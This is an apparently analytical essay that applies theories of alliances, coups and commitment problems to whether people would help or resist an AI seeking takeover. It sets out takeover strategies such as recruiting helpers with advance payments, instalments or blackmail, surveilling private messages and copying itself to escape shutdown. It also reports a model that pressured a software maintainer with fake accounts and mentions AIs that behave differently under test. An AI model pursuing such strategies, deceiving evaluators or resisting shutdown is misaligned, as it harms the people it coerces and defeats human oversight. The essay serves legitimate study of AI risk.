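The theory is better at explaining why revolutions surprise people than at forecasting them. If nobody can observe tipping points in advance, the theory will fit almost any sudden collapse afterwards, and almost any regime that survives. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test whether hidden preferences can explain why revolutionary cascades are possible but rare. Among the ten people facing the AI, a lack of visible opposition would show neither that they accept it nor that an uprising is close.

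Cascades can also favour the stronger side. If praising an AI became the way to get a job or avoid suspicion, people might praise it despite privately fearing it, and their praise would persuade others that opposition was hopeless.

An AI might foresee an uprising better than the Shah did, who thought as late as June 1978 that the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe. If it had access to private messages, it could learn who was close to opposing it publicly before those people knew about each other. The Shah also fell partly because oil workers went on strike and soldiers stopped obeying him. An AI that no longer needed human workers or soldiers could ignore a cascade of public opposition unless it led to physical attacks.

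### The AI's supporters must coordinate too

While an AI does depend on human helpers, they face a version of the resisters' problem. A guard who stays at his post when the other guards have left may be the only one to face the crowd. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, model a regime with opponents who decide whether to rebel and supporters who decide whether to stay loyal. The regime survives if

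*w* + *λE* > *R*.

In this inequality, *w* is the regime's strength without its supporters, *λ* is the supporters' importance relative to the opponents, *E* is the share of supporters who stay loyal, and *R* is the share of opponents who rebel. Supporters are more likely to desert when they expect many opponents to rebel, and opponents are more likely to rebel when they expect many supporters to desert.

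If everyone has only private information, the derivation in the last game extends to both groups. Let rebellion cost an opponent *Cᵣ* and loyalty cost a supporter *Cₐ*. The opponents win if

*w* < 1 − *Cᵣ* − *λ*(1 − *Cₐ*).

If *Cᵣ* = 0.7, *Cₐ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.2, the opponents win when *w* is below 0.2. If copies of the AI that never waver do the supporters' work instead, *E* is always 1, and the opponents win only when *w* is below 0.1. In this example, human helpers who watch each other nervously are worth half as much to the AI as equally capable helpers whose loyalty is certain.

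Punishing opponents and rewarding supporters have similar effects in this model. Punishment discourages rebellion, which makes supporters more confident that the regime will last. When rewards keep supporters loyal, opponents become less confident that the regime will fall. An AI that could not punish people might achieve much the same effect by rewarding its helpers more.

Tyson and Smith also find that public information affects both groups equally, even when supporters have much better private information than opponents. A well-informed supporter still has to worry about the reactions of people who are badly informed. A government that publicly showed an AI had lost control of its main computers could therefore encourage resisters and unsettle the AI's helpers at the same time. An AI would gain just as much from a public display of strength.

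### What soldiers do in a coup

Coups give some of the best evidence about armed people who have to guess what others will do. Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants, mostly about Ghana. He treats coups as coordination games, which he defines as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Some scholars had instead treated them as battles, which the stronger force wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins.

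Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers told him their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined the side that seemed more likely to win. Coup leaders who seize a radio station therefore do best to announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army supports them. If enough officers believe that other officers will believe this, the announcement can come true.

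Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. The government had helped him by broadcasting warnings and pleading with people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. In Moscow in August 1991, coup leaders surrounded Boris Yeltsin in the Russian parliament with far superior forces. Yeltsin's allies spread reports that the army was abandoning the coup leaders, who began to doubt that their troops would obey an order to attack and called off the assault. The coup then collapsed.

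Even a group that agrees may be unable to act until its members discover that they agree. In 1978 nearly all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove the head of state, Ignatius Acheampong, but meeting without him would have raised suspicion. Acheampong then sent a general a letter criticising the command structure. The general used it as an excuse to call meetings, and the officers soon removed Acheampong without bloodshed. An AI that could listen to every meeting might not make the same mistake.

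This evidence has limits. Seven of the eight coup attempts that Singh studied closely took place in Ghana, and officers describing their choices years later may admit more readily to prudence than to political motives. Australian Outlook adds that the statistics rest on two factors, the rank of the plotters and the results of earlier coups. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often, but this could be because senior officers command more troops.

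Orbach argues that beliefs mattered more than Singh allows. In July 1944, the officers who tried to overthrow Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Few believed them once it was clear that Hitler had survived the bomb, because both sides knew how strongly German soldiers admired him. In Japan in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards a group of young rebels until the Emperor ordered the army to suppress them. In both cases, loyalty influenced even officers who did not feel it, because they expected many others to act on it. A widely shared conviction that nobody should serve an AI could work in the same way.

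In Turkey in 2016, coup plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Modern communications make it harder for one side to silence the other, though an AI might be able to if it controlled the phone networks. But radio announcements were powerful because listeners knew that everyone else had heard them too. Private messages, however persuasive, would not have this effect, because recipients would not know what others had heard.

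Most officers in a coup could expect to keep their careers, or at least their lives, whichever side won. Waltz thought joining the winner was sensible in such contests. The evidence from coups is therefore a fair guide to how people might treat an AI that seemed likely to leave its defeated opponents alone. It probably overstates how readily people would join an AI they expected to kill them.

### Side-taking in the laboratory

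Experiments let researchers vary the players' strength directly. Vinacke and Arkoff (1957) had 30 groups of three students play a board game for 100 points. Each player moved forward by the roll of a die multiplied by a weight, so the player with the largest weight would always win if nobody formed an alliance. Two players could combine their weights if they agreed on how to divide the points. When the weights were 4, 3 and 2, any pair could beat the remaining player. The two weaker players joined against the strongest in 67 per cent of the alliances that formed, compared with the third expected by chance.

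This looks like Waltz's claim that secondary states flock to the weaker side. But the player with a weight of 4 needed an ally to win, just as the other two did, so the extra weight gave no real advantage in bargaining. Kelley and Arrowood (1960) suspected that the students had misunderstood this. They let players keep the same weights over a long series of games, and by the end all three alliances were about equally common. Vinacke objected that players in a long series get bored or turn against whoever has the most points.

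Games in which one player really is stronger are more relevant to the comparison with an AI. *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions* (Vinacke and Gullickson, 1963) reviews games in which one player could beat the other two combined. Few alliances formed, and those that did tended to include the strongest player, so the students rarely balanced against a player they could not beat together.

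Oliver studied a situation between these extremes, known as an apex game. The strong player needs one ally to win, but the weak players can win only if all of them unite. Eighteen groups of three students played the weak side over nine rounds, with $2.70 at stake in each. The experimenter's assistant played the strong side, following a script. In each round he offered one student an even split, and he chose a different student the next time. A student who accepted got $1.35, whereas each student got 90 cents if all three united. But if one student accepted in every round and they took turns, each would average only 45 cents per round.

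The weak players united in 20 per cent of rounds. In other groups, students could punish one another after each round by taking away up to 90 cents, anonymously and at no cost to themselves. The weak players in those groups united in 62 per cent of rounds. Afterwards, 81 per cent of the students who could punish thought uniting every time was the best way to earn money, compared with 15 per cent of those who could not. Nearly half of the students who could punish felt sorry for the strong player.

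An AI that needed human help and could choose among many helpers would be in the strong player's position. But each student had only two others on their own side, and anonymity protected them from revenge. Millions of people would find it much harder to refuse unanimously, and someone would have to find out whom to punish.

None of these games tests whether people join a side simply because others have. In *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment*, DeScioli and Kimbrough (2018) had eight players take part in disputes over a prize worth real money. Two players at a time fought over the prize, the others took sides by ranking their loyalty to everyone in the group, and the player with more supporters won. Alliances formed quickly, and more formed when players knew more about each other's loyalties. When players could not communicate, the researchers saw little evidence of this kind of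 bandwagoning. When players could send public messages, some groups agreed to support the same side in each dispute and take turns winning, which spared them the costs of fighting.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people naturally drift towards whoever is winning. But no player in the game was much stronger than the rest, and choosing the losing side cost only a little money, whereas an officer who does so in a coup might be killed. Some groups reached complete agreement once they could talk, which is encouraging for resistance to an AI. However, they were agreeing on how to share out prizes, and no outsider was listening or offering them money to break the agreement.

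People who can form alliances will not necessarily use them against the strong. In *How Alliances Form and Conflict Ensues* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), players began as equals and could form friendly and hostile links with each other. A group could leave everyone in peace, which produced the most wealth overall, or gang up on one member and divide the victim's resources.

### Would humanity unite?

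In 1987 Ronald Reagan told the United Nations that "our differences worldwide would vanish" quickly if humanity faced an alien threat. The online essay *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?* applies the remark to an AI with goals of its own. It accepts that humanity might unite, but suggests that unity among strong states could leave weaker ones worse off. If keeping powerful countries in the coalition mattered more than anything else, Western governments might stop objecting to China's policy on Taiwan or to Russia's war in Ukraine.

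Reagan's claim holds only if a common threat is enough to produce a common response. Olson's argument implies the opposite for large groups, because people are most tempted to free-ride when they all want the same thing. Governments have sometimes cooperated against a common threat and sometimes not. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, despite the Cold War. But in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, France and Germany restricted mask exports while Italy, their partner in the European Union, was running short. Unlike a virus, an AI could also offer a government a reward for helping it.

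Human invaders have made such offers successfully. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, steel weapons and horses, which nobody there had seen before. The Tlaxcalans first fought him and then joined him against the Aztecs, their old enemies. By 1521 tens of thousands of Indigenous allies were helping him besiege the Aztec capital. These allies did not see the conflict as one between the people of Mexico and an alien threat, and someone with a human enemy nearby might not see a conflict between humans and an AI that way either.

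A common threat can unite rivals without ending the conflict between them. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war in 1937 to fight Japan. In January 1941, while Japanese troops still occupied much of the country, Nationalist forces attacked a Communist army and killed or captured thousands of its soldiers.

A threat of extinction would improve the chances of unity less than it might seem. It would lower the cost of resisting, as it did for the accountant, but almost all of the benefit would be shared, since everyone would survive if the resistance succeeded. In the regime-change game, the limit depends on *c*/(1 − *k*), and the threat shrinks both *c* and 1 − *k*. If *c* falls to 0.1 while *k* rises to 0.9, the limit is still zero.

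Reagan was speaking to governments, and his claim is more plausible for them than for individuals. A few great powers can each expect to affect the outcome, as the example of five states showed. A government can also compel its citizens to help, so it does not need millions of volunteers. Humanity could therefore act together without a spontaneous uprising if governments chose to oppose the AI while they could still enforce their own laws.

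The number of governments that would have to agree depends on what the AI needs. If a majority of the world's 195 or so countries is enough to stop it, and each joins with probability 0.99, success is practically certain. But if the AI can survive with a single country hosting its computers, every country has to refuse, and at the same probability the chance that they all do is about 14 per cent.

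## Whether the stronger side can be trusted to reward its helpers

An AI that needed only one country, or one engineer, would have to make only one attractive offer. A promise of reward after victory is worth something only if the AI keeps it. In the autumn of 1938, while Germany was breaking up Czechoslovakia, Poland seized the district around Těšín. Savic and Shirkey treat this as limited bandwagoning. Józef Lipski, the Polish ambassador in Berlin, believed that Germany could not deal with the Soviet Union without Polish help. But in August 1939 Germany made its pact with the Soviet Union, and nine days later Germany invaded Poland.

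### The commitment problem

A helper usually has to act first. If the accountant wants to trade access to her employer's files for a comfortable life later, she must open them while the AI still needs them. Once it has won, rewarding her would use some of its resources, and it could ignore her without consequence. The AI may be sincere when it makes the promise, but nobody can hold it to the promise afterwards. If she foresees this, she will refuse. The weaker factions Christia describes faced the same commitment problem when they considered joining the strongest one.

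A sincere promise from an AI may be even less reliable than one from a government. A government can change its mind or give way to a more aggressive one, as Savic and Shirkey point out. A developer can retrain an AI, or the AI can build a more capable successor, which might not regard the old promises as its own.

Savic and Shirkey use a formal model to argue that all balancing results from commitment problems. If China could irrevocably give up its claims in the South China Sea, for example, its neighbours would have little reason to sacrifice trade with China to arm against it. The claim follows partly from their definition, which counts a response as balancing only if the threat has not yet materialised. But it suggests that an AI nobody can trust would have trouble convincing its helpers that it will reward them, as well as convincing everyone else that it will show restraint.

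The accountant's inequality can include this doubt. Let *k* be the chance that the AI, having won, keeps its promise to treat helpers better than resisters. If it breaks the promise, suppose that it treats both alike. Helping is then the better choice when

*pkG* > (1 − *p*)*L*,

or, rearranged, when *k* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*/(*pG*). With *p* = 0.9, *G* = 0.4 and *L* = 1, *k* must exceed 0.1/0.36, or about 0.28. She would help an AI that she expected to cheat her more often than not. At *p* = 0.8 she would need a *k* of about 0.63, and at *p* = 0.99 only about 0.03.

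However, it would be a mistake to raise *p* in this way without also changing *k*. Savic and Shirkey observe that a weak challenger cannot deliver the spoils it promises, while a very strong one does not need to offer any, so a small state can expect most from a challenger of moderate strength. Suppose, as an extreme case, that *k* = 1 − *p*, so that the AI becomes less reliable exactly as fast as it becomes more likely to win. The inequality then reduces to *pG* > *L*. With *G* at 0.4 and *L* at 1, this is never true, so she should not help at any *p* below 1.

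An AI's threats are easier to believe than its promises of reward. It has a reason to punish resisters during the contest, because punishment deters others, and people can see it happen. They cannot see in advance what it will do for its helpers after the contest.

### What protects a small ally

Finland fought beside Germany against the Soviet Union from 1941, but it kept command of its own army. In September 1944, when Germany was losing, Finland made peace with Moscow and turned its army on the German troops who were slow to leave. Germany had to treat the Finns with some care because they could fight and could change sides.

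A person has no army, and a firm has a few guards at most. An armed faction has forces, but these can make the winner more eager to get rid of it. Ernst Röhm led the SA, the Nazi party's street army, which had helped Hitler to power and had several million members by 1934. Hitler had him shot that summer. A helper's forces protect it only if the winner would lose more by destroying them than by keeping its word.

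Being able to switch sides would protect anyone who helped an AI during the contest. The accountant could threaten to tell the police what she knew, and a firm could threaten to switch off its computers. A lasting takeover would remove this protection, unless there were still rival AIs that wanted human help.

The prospect of future dealings can also give a winner reason to keep its promises. A great power that cheats one ally will find it harder to recruit the next, and states judge an offer partly by the record of the state making it. An AI could build up a good record over years of small transactions. This record would be weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI that planned to cheat the accountant after its victory would also pay her promptly until then. If she initially thinks that half of all such AIs would honour the final promise, and honest and dishonest AIs alike always pay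 on time beforehand, three years of punctual payments leave her estimate of *k* at 0.5. By the earlier calculation, that is still enough for her to help. An AI that had taken over for good would lose little by cheating her unless it expected to deal later with others who knew how it had behaved.

The winner's need for a helper also protects him, whether or not he was loyal. After 1945 the United States brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to America. One of them, Wernher von Braun, did very well there even though he had served the enemy and his rockets had killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp. An engineer whose skills an AI needs could also expect decent treatment whichever side he had taken. This makes his life under the AI better but adds nothing to *G*, so it gives him no reason to help.

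Movements are in the weakest position after a takeover. A movement can offer an AI public approval or an end to protests, and both lose their value once the AI can ignore the public. A firm can offer skilled staff who work well together, but the AI might hire them one at a time and leave the owners with nothing.

An AI might be able to bind itself in a way states cannot, by altering its own program and showing people the result. At present nobody can read the inside of an AI system well enough to check such a promise. States have made agreements without trust when they could check compliance. Ronald Reagan did not trust the Soviet Union, but he signed a treaty with it on medium-range missiles in the 1980s because inspectors could count the missiles. Even if people could check an AI's alteration, the AI could alter itself again after it had won, when no inspector could stop it.

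### Payment in advance

South Korea, Thailand and the Philippines sent troops to Vietnam in large part because the United States promised them economic and military aid. Savic and Shirkey note that these countries knew the aid would arrive whatever happened in the war, and they did receive it even though the Americans failed. Promises of territory are less certain, because the land usually belongs to somebody else. In November 1940, for example, Germany tried to win over Yugoslavia by offering it the Greek port of Salonika, which Germany did not hold.

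An immediate payment can win the accountant's help even for an AI that will kill her, as the extinction example showed. If the payment is worth *a*, helping is better when

*a* + *pkG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

If she is certain that the AI will break every later promise (*k* = 0), an advance payment worth just over 0.1 would secure her help at *p* = 0.9, but at *p* = 0.5 it would have to be worth more than 0.5. An AI with money can therefore recruit people who don't trust it at all, and it can pay them least when they already expect it to win.

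If the AI pays a helper in advance, the commitment problem moves to her side, since she could take the money and go to the police. The AI could reduce this risk by paying in instalments, or by using her first small favour to blackmail her into larger ones. It could pay a guard or a technician monthly, so that neither side ever has to trust the other for much. But it could hardly give someone a province to govern or an extra century of life in advance, so a person who would help only for a reward on that scale has to rely on *k*.

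### What past helpers received

Investors in Berlin valued firms' political connections in 1933. Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), collected monthly share prices for 751 firms between April 1932 and May 1933. They counted a firm as connected to the Nazi party if the firm, one of its managers or a member of its supervisory board had given the party money or important political support, such as signing a petition that asked President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor. About one firm in seven was connected, including many of the largest, and together the connected firms made up more than half of the market by value.

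In the two months before Hitler took office, firms connected to the Nazi party did not do significantly better than other firms. Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, their shares gained about 7 per cent more than other firms' shares, or about 8 per cent more after adjusting for size, dividends and Jewish ownership. Ferguson and Voth found the same advantage in nine of eleven industries, and expected weapons orders did not explain it.

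Connected firms outperformed the others by only about 2 per cent in the month Hitler became chancellor, when many people expected his government to be short-lived. They gained another 4.5 per cent on the others the following month, when the government suspended civil liberties, crushed the Communist party and won an election. After that the advantage stopped growing. These gains depend on *p*, *k* and *G* together, so we cannot tell how much they reflect confidence that Hitler would last and how much they reflect confidence that he would be grateful.

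Some of the helpers joined late, on 20 February 1933, when a group of industrialists met at the Berlin residence of Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's ministers, and set up a campaign fund of three million Reichsmarks. Göring told them that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. They were paying to abolish elections, one of the few institutions that could later have made the winner keep its word. When Ferguson and Voth leave out the firms whose only connection was this meeting, the advantage falls to about 6.5 per cent.

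Share prices reflect what investors expected, but the firms' later experience was mixed. The government dissolved the trade unions in May 1933, and rearmament brought heavy industry large orders. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate and one of the party's earliest big donors, objected to the war in 1939 and fled abroad. The government confiscated his property and later held him in concentration camps. It rewarded industrialists as long as they were useful and obedient, and Thyssen's earlier help did not protect him after he opposed the war.

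The Indigenous allies of Cortés also received part of what they had been promised. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. According to later Tlaxcalan accounts, the lords of the city agreed to go on fighting in return for a share of the spoils, control of neighbouring towns such as Cholula, and permanent freedom from tribute. Cortés was too weak to refuse. After the victory Tlaxcala did not get Cholula, and the Spaniards demanded maize from it every year. But the Crown did not put Tlaxcala under a private Spanish master, as it did many other cities, and it let a Tlaxcalan council run local affairs.

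Other allies did worse. In 1560 the council of Huejotzingo, a nearby city that had also fought for Cortés, wrote to the king of Spain to complain that its tribute was ruinous and that he had forgotten its services. The Crown had some reason to keep Tlaxcala content, because Tlaxcala had sent embassies to Spain to press its claims and went on supplying soldiers and settlers for Spanish expansion. Meanwhile, epidemics killed most of the people of central Mexico, whichever side they had taken.

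In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo compared the conquest to a possible AI takeover. He argued that a small force with moderate advantages in technology and experience can take over a much larger society, partly by exploiting its divisions. This helps explain how an AI might win with human allies. But the precedent may overstate how well those allies would fare afterwards, because Spain's colony depended on Indigenous labour for food, buildings and silver, and an AI might not need human labour.

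### Bargaining between people and AIs

Helpers would have nothing to offer if humanity and the AI settled their dispute without fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a theory of war associated with the political scientist James Fearon to ask how likely that is. Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 1, the AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humanity. These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than 1, so some peaceful division would leave both sides better off than war. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

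On this theory, war between rational opponents needs a special explanation. One possible explanation is that they disagree about *p*. Goldstein thinks this is likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and people may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them. Another explanation is the commitment problem, which becomes severe when one side is growing stronger.

In a simple two-round example, each round has resources worth 1. A war in the first round decides who gets the resources of both rounds and destroys a fifth of them. The AI would win a war with probability 0.1 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. Fighting in the first round is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humanity. If humanity waits, the AI can insist on at least 0.72 in the second round, because a war then would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to it. That leaves humanity with at most 0.28. Even if the AI gave up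 everything in the first round, humanity would end with no more than 1.28, so it does better to fight at once.

Both sides would do better with a deal that gave humanity three-quarters of the resources in each round than with an early war. Humanity would get 1.5 instead of 1.44, and the AI 0.5 instead of 0.16. But in the second round the AI could get 0.72 by fighting and only 0.25 by keeping the deal.

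Goldstein expects such shifts because developers keep adding data and computing power, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and because AIs may improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since gradual change leaves time to renegotiate. Some compromises would themselves shift the balance of power. For example, an AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker and would have to trust people not to use it.

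Goldstein assumes that the AI's goals conflict with ours, that it plans strategically and that its power is roughly equal to humanity's. The result about commitment depends on the expected growth in the AI's power, because if *p* stayed at 0.1, the deal would hold. Goldstein deliberately leaves out an AI that is vastly stronger. Such an AI would lose almost nothing in a war, so avoiding war would save very little for the two sides to share.

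His proposed remedies include limits on the growth of AI abilities and more trade between people and AIs. To encourage this trade, he would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, an idea he developed with Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Salib and Goldstein start from a game in which humanity and an AI each choose once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would get more if neither did.

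If peace also allows trade worth *V* to each side, leaving a peaceful partner alone brings 3,000 + *V*. This beats the 5,000 from a surprise attack when *V* is above 2,000, so peace can last if future trade is worth more than the extra gain from striking first. Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. The model treats humanity as a single player, so it leaves out the individual helper who might decide the outcome.

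The AI would have to trust people too, since a parliament that granted it rights could repeal them. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes replacing human control of AIs with a contract that benefits both sides, arguing that people cannot keep a permanent advantage over systems that surpass them. If so, that also raises the question of what would make the AI keep to the contract after people lose their advantage.

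The possibility of lawful trade also gives an AI's helpers a reason to doubt that it would reward them. An AI whose promises people could believe might not need to take over, because it could sell its work, buy property and grow rich within the law, while people retired on their share of the wealth. If people could not believe its promises, its helpers should not count on them.

This argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would choose violence whenever it could win, but it does not show that an AI with believable promises would prefer trade. Suppose lawful trade would eventually give the AI 30 per cent of the world's resources. A successful takeover would give it 95 per cent and its helpers 5 per cent, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. An AI that cared only about its expected share would attempt the takeover if its chance of success was above 0.3/0.95, or about 32 per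 cent. While it was weak, such an AI would still have good reason to trade honestly, so people could not easily tell whether it meant to continue.

### An AI that wants what people produce

Even without a binding promise, a stronger AI might leave people something because it profits from them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own and produce. As long as governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, it limits what it takes because people can move to a rival that takes less.

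If it has no rivals, people cannot escape it, and its patience becomes decisive. Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, *s* what it can seize in each later round from people who have lost the will or the means to produce much, and *T* what it gets in every round from a moderate tax. A unit of zinc in the next round is worth *δ* units to it today. Taxing is better than seizing everything if

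*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the AI taxes people as long as *δ* is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that researchers who want to make AIs safer by making them short-sighted could make a powerful one more destructive.

This result depends on the assumption that *T* is larger than *s*, so the AI gets more zinc by taxing people than by dispossessing them. Suppose instead that it could run the seized mines with machines and get 5 units a round. The left side of the condition is then 5*δ* and the right side is 6, so no *δ* below 1 is high enough. A patient AI now has more reason to seize the mines, because it would get the higher output for many rounds.

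Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI might leave zinc production to people because it has more valuable uses for its computing power. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work will pay for the food, land and energy they need. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The animals could still pull ploughs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

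In the bleakest version of the model, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People who expect theft produce only enough to live on, and the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it is patient enough to wait for delivery, it pays in advance. Thompson takes this idea from research on bandits and producers in precolonial west central Africa. The model leaves out that a strong enough party can force people to produce goods that do not yet exist. This happened later in the same region. In the 1890s, agents of the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, took women hostage until the men of their villages brought in enough rubber. Thompson does consider enslavement, and argues that a patient owner would at least keep its slaves fed and healthy.

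None of this gives anyone a reason to help the AI win, because a miner who resisted it could produce as much zinc and pay as much tax as one who helped.

### When the AI needs people less

An AI's need for people could shrink without any takeover or broken promise. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on them. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and their spending determines much of what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Competition would push firms and governments to let AIs take over this work, because those that kept people on would fall behind.

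People who owned shares or received public payments could grow richer for a long time while losing influence. Later they might have to bid for land and energy against AI businesses that could pay more. Kulveit and colleagues compare the loss of political influence to that in "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to citizens whose taxes they do not need.

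The argument depends on AIs eventually doing nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, and on competition overcoming attempts to hold the change back. The first assumption matters more, because if power stations or chip factories still could not run without human technicians, those technicians would keep the kind of leverage that the French miners had over the Germans.

Oil states also show that how a government treats people depends on more than whether it needs them. Kuwait does not tax its citizens' incomes, yet it gives them public jobs, free health care and help with housing. Foreigners do most of the work there and receive far less. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Institutions that already protect people can survive after those people's labour is no longer needed, as long as nobody has both the power and a reason to abolish those institutions.

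Whether helpers can rely on an AI's promise depends partly on when it falls due. An engineer who keeps the AI's computers running can insist on good treatment this year, because a strike would shut the computers down. If machines can do the repairs in five years, a strike will no longer threaten the AI, so a promise due then will have lost its main protection, even if the AI has never broken one before.

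## What counts as siding with an AI

It is harder to tell whether someone is siding with an AI than with a state. In the summer of 1939, a Polish officer knew which state was threatening his country, where its border ran and roughly how many divisions it could send across. An accountant would find it harder to describe the AI at her firm. It might run as thousands of copies in data centres on three continents, and her bank, her doctor and the tax office might all pay the same company to use it. It would have no territory, government or army of its own, at least at first. She might help it without realising, or think she was helping it when she was helping the company that sells it.

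### Walt's four components

Walt's theory uses the level of threat to predict opposition, so applying it to an AI requires a way to measure that threat. This is difficult even when the threat is a state. In *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"*, Walt (2002) conceded that nobody had found a valid way to combine his four components of threat, and that each could be hard to measure alone.

For an AI, aggregate power would include the computing power it runs on, the number and ability of its copies, and the money, people and machines it can direct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. It is also hard to tell whose power it is, which was clear for German steel mills because they worked for Germany. A data centre in Texas that runs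 a million copies of a model adds to the strength of the United States and of the company that owns it, but it adds to the AI's own strength only if the copies would act against their owners. The AI has almost no power of its own if none of the copies would do so, while the company has much less power than it thinks if they all would.

Walt argued that states balance against a growing power only until it becomes so strong that they see balancing as futile and fear attracting its attention. *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World*, William Wohlforth's chapter in the same book, describes Europe in May 1811, when five coalitions against Napoleon had failed and Russia, which could have opposed him, was helping France against Britain. The other great powers joined the final, successful coalition after events in Spain and Russia had shown that France was weaker than they had believed. Companies that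 sell AI have a commercial reason to advertise its strength, and such advertising could persuade people too early that opposition is futile.

Physical proximity, Walt's second component, means little for an AI, which can reach a computer in Peru as easily as one next door. A better measure would be how much of an organisation's work the AI can affect, and how hard it would be to remove. A chatbot that a hospital's doctors occasionally consult is distant, while a system that orders the drugs and schedules the operations is very close. On Walt's reasoning, a hospital with the second system should be more alarmed. But it would also find the AI harder to oppose, because it would have to treat its patients without the system. States rarely depend in this way on a neighbour's army, so proximity to an AI could push firms and governments either to oppose it or to side with it.

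Distance can also make a strong power acceptable as a leader. Walt quotes a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on leadership by one of their own countries. Two governments, or two feuding company departments, might similarly accept decisions from an AI that they would never accept from each other.

Walt's third component, offensive capability, covers long-range military forces and political weapons such as a contagious ideology. For an AI, it would include hacking and persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In July 2026, during a test with its cyber safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's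 maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, described this in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted.

Some capabilities that look defensive belong here too. Russia and China objected to American missile defences because these could weaken their ability to deter an attack. An AI that spread copies of itself across the internet would take away people's simplest means of deterring it, the threat to switch it off, even though it would not be attacking anyone.

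States judge one another's intentions partly from past conduct. Walt argued that opposition to the United States after the Cold War was weak partly because no major power seemed to fear an American conquest. People would probably judge an AI by its manner, its maker's promises and the behaviour of earlier versions, although further training could change its goals. Rendall and colleagues add that AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good intentions.

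Robert Powell, whose formal model Walt discusses, found that states usually prefer waiting or bandwagoning to balancing, but that they gain less from bandwagoning if the attacker is more willing than others to use force. An AI that millions of people found polite and helpful would seem less willing to use force than Nazi Germany did, so siding with it would be more attractive.

People would also have to compare the AI with other dangers. Walt notes that the states of Central and Eastern Europe did not balance vigorously against Germany in the 1930s because they also feared the Soviet Union and one another. He expects states to stay neutral or hedge when threats are diffuse. The accountant might fear an AI, the company that built it and a hostile government with its own AI, and opposing one could help another.

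### Four things to side with

Someone who appears to side with an AI may be siding with the system itself, with the company that makes it, with a government or leader who uses it, or with one AI against another. Suppose a court orders a company to shut down a model that has broken into other firms' computers, and a technician secretly keeps it running. She may be fond of the model or expect a reward from it. She may own shares in the company and want to save its main product. She may support a president who has told the company to ignore the court. Or she may think the rival's model that would replace it is more dangerous.

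In each case she does the same thing, and the model gets the same immediate benefit. Her reasons help predict what she will do next. If the company gave in to the court, a shareholder would probably switch the model off, while someone devoted to the model might try to smuggle out a copy. A supporter of the president would wait for the president's decision. A technician who feared the rival's model would have no reason to continue if the rival withdrew that model.

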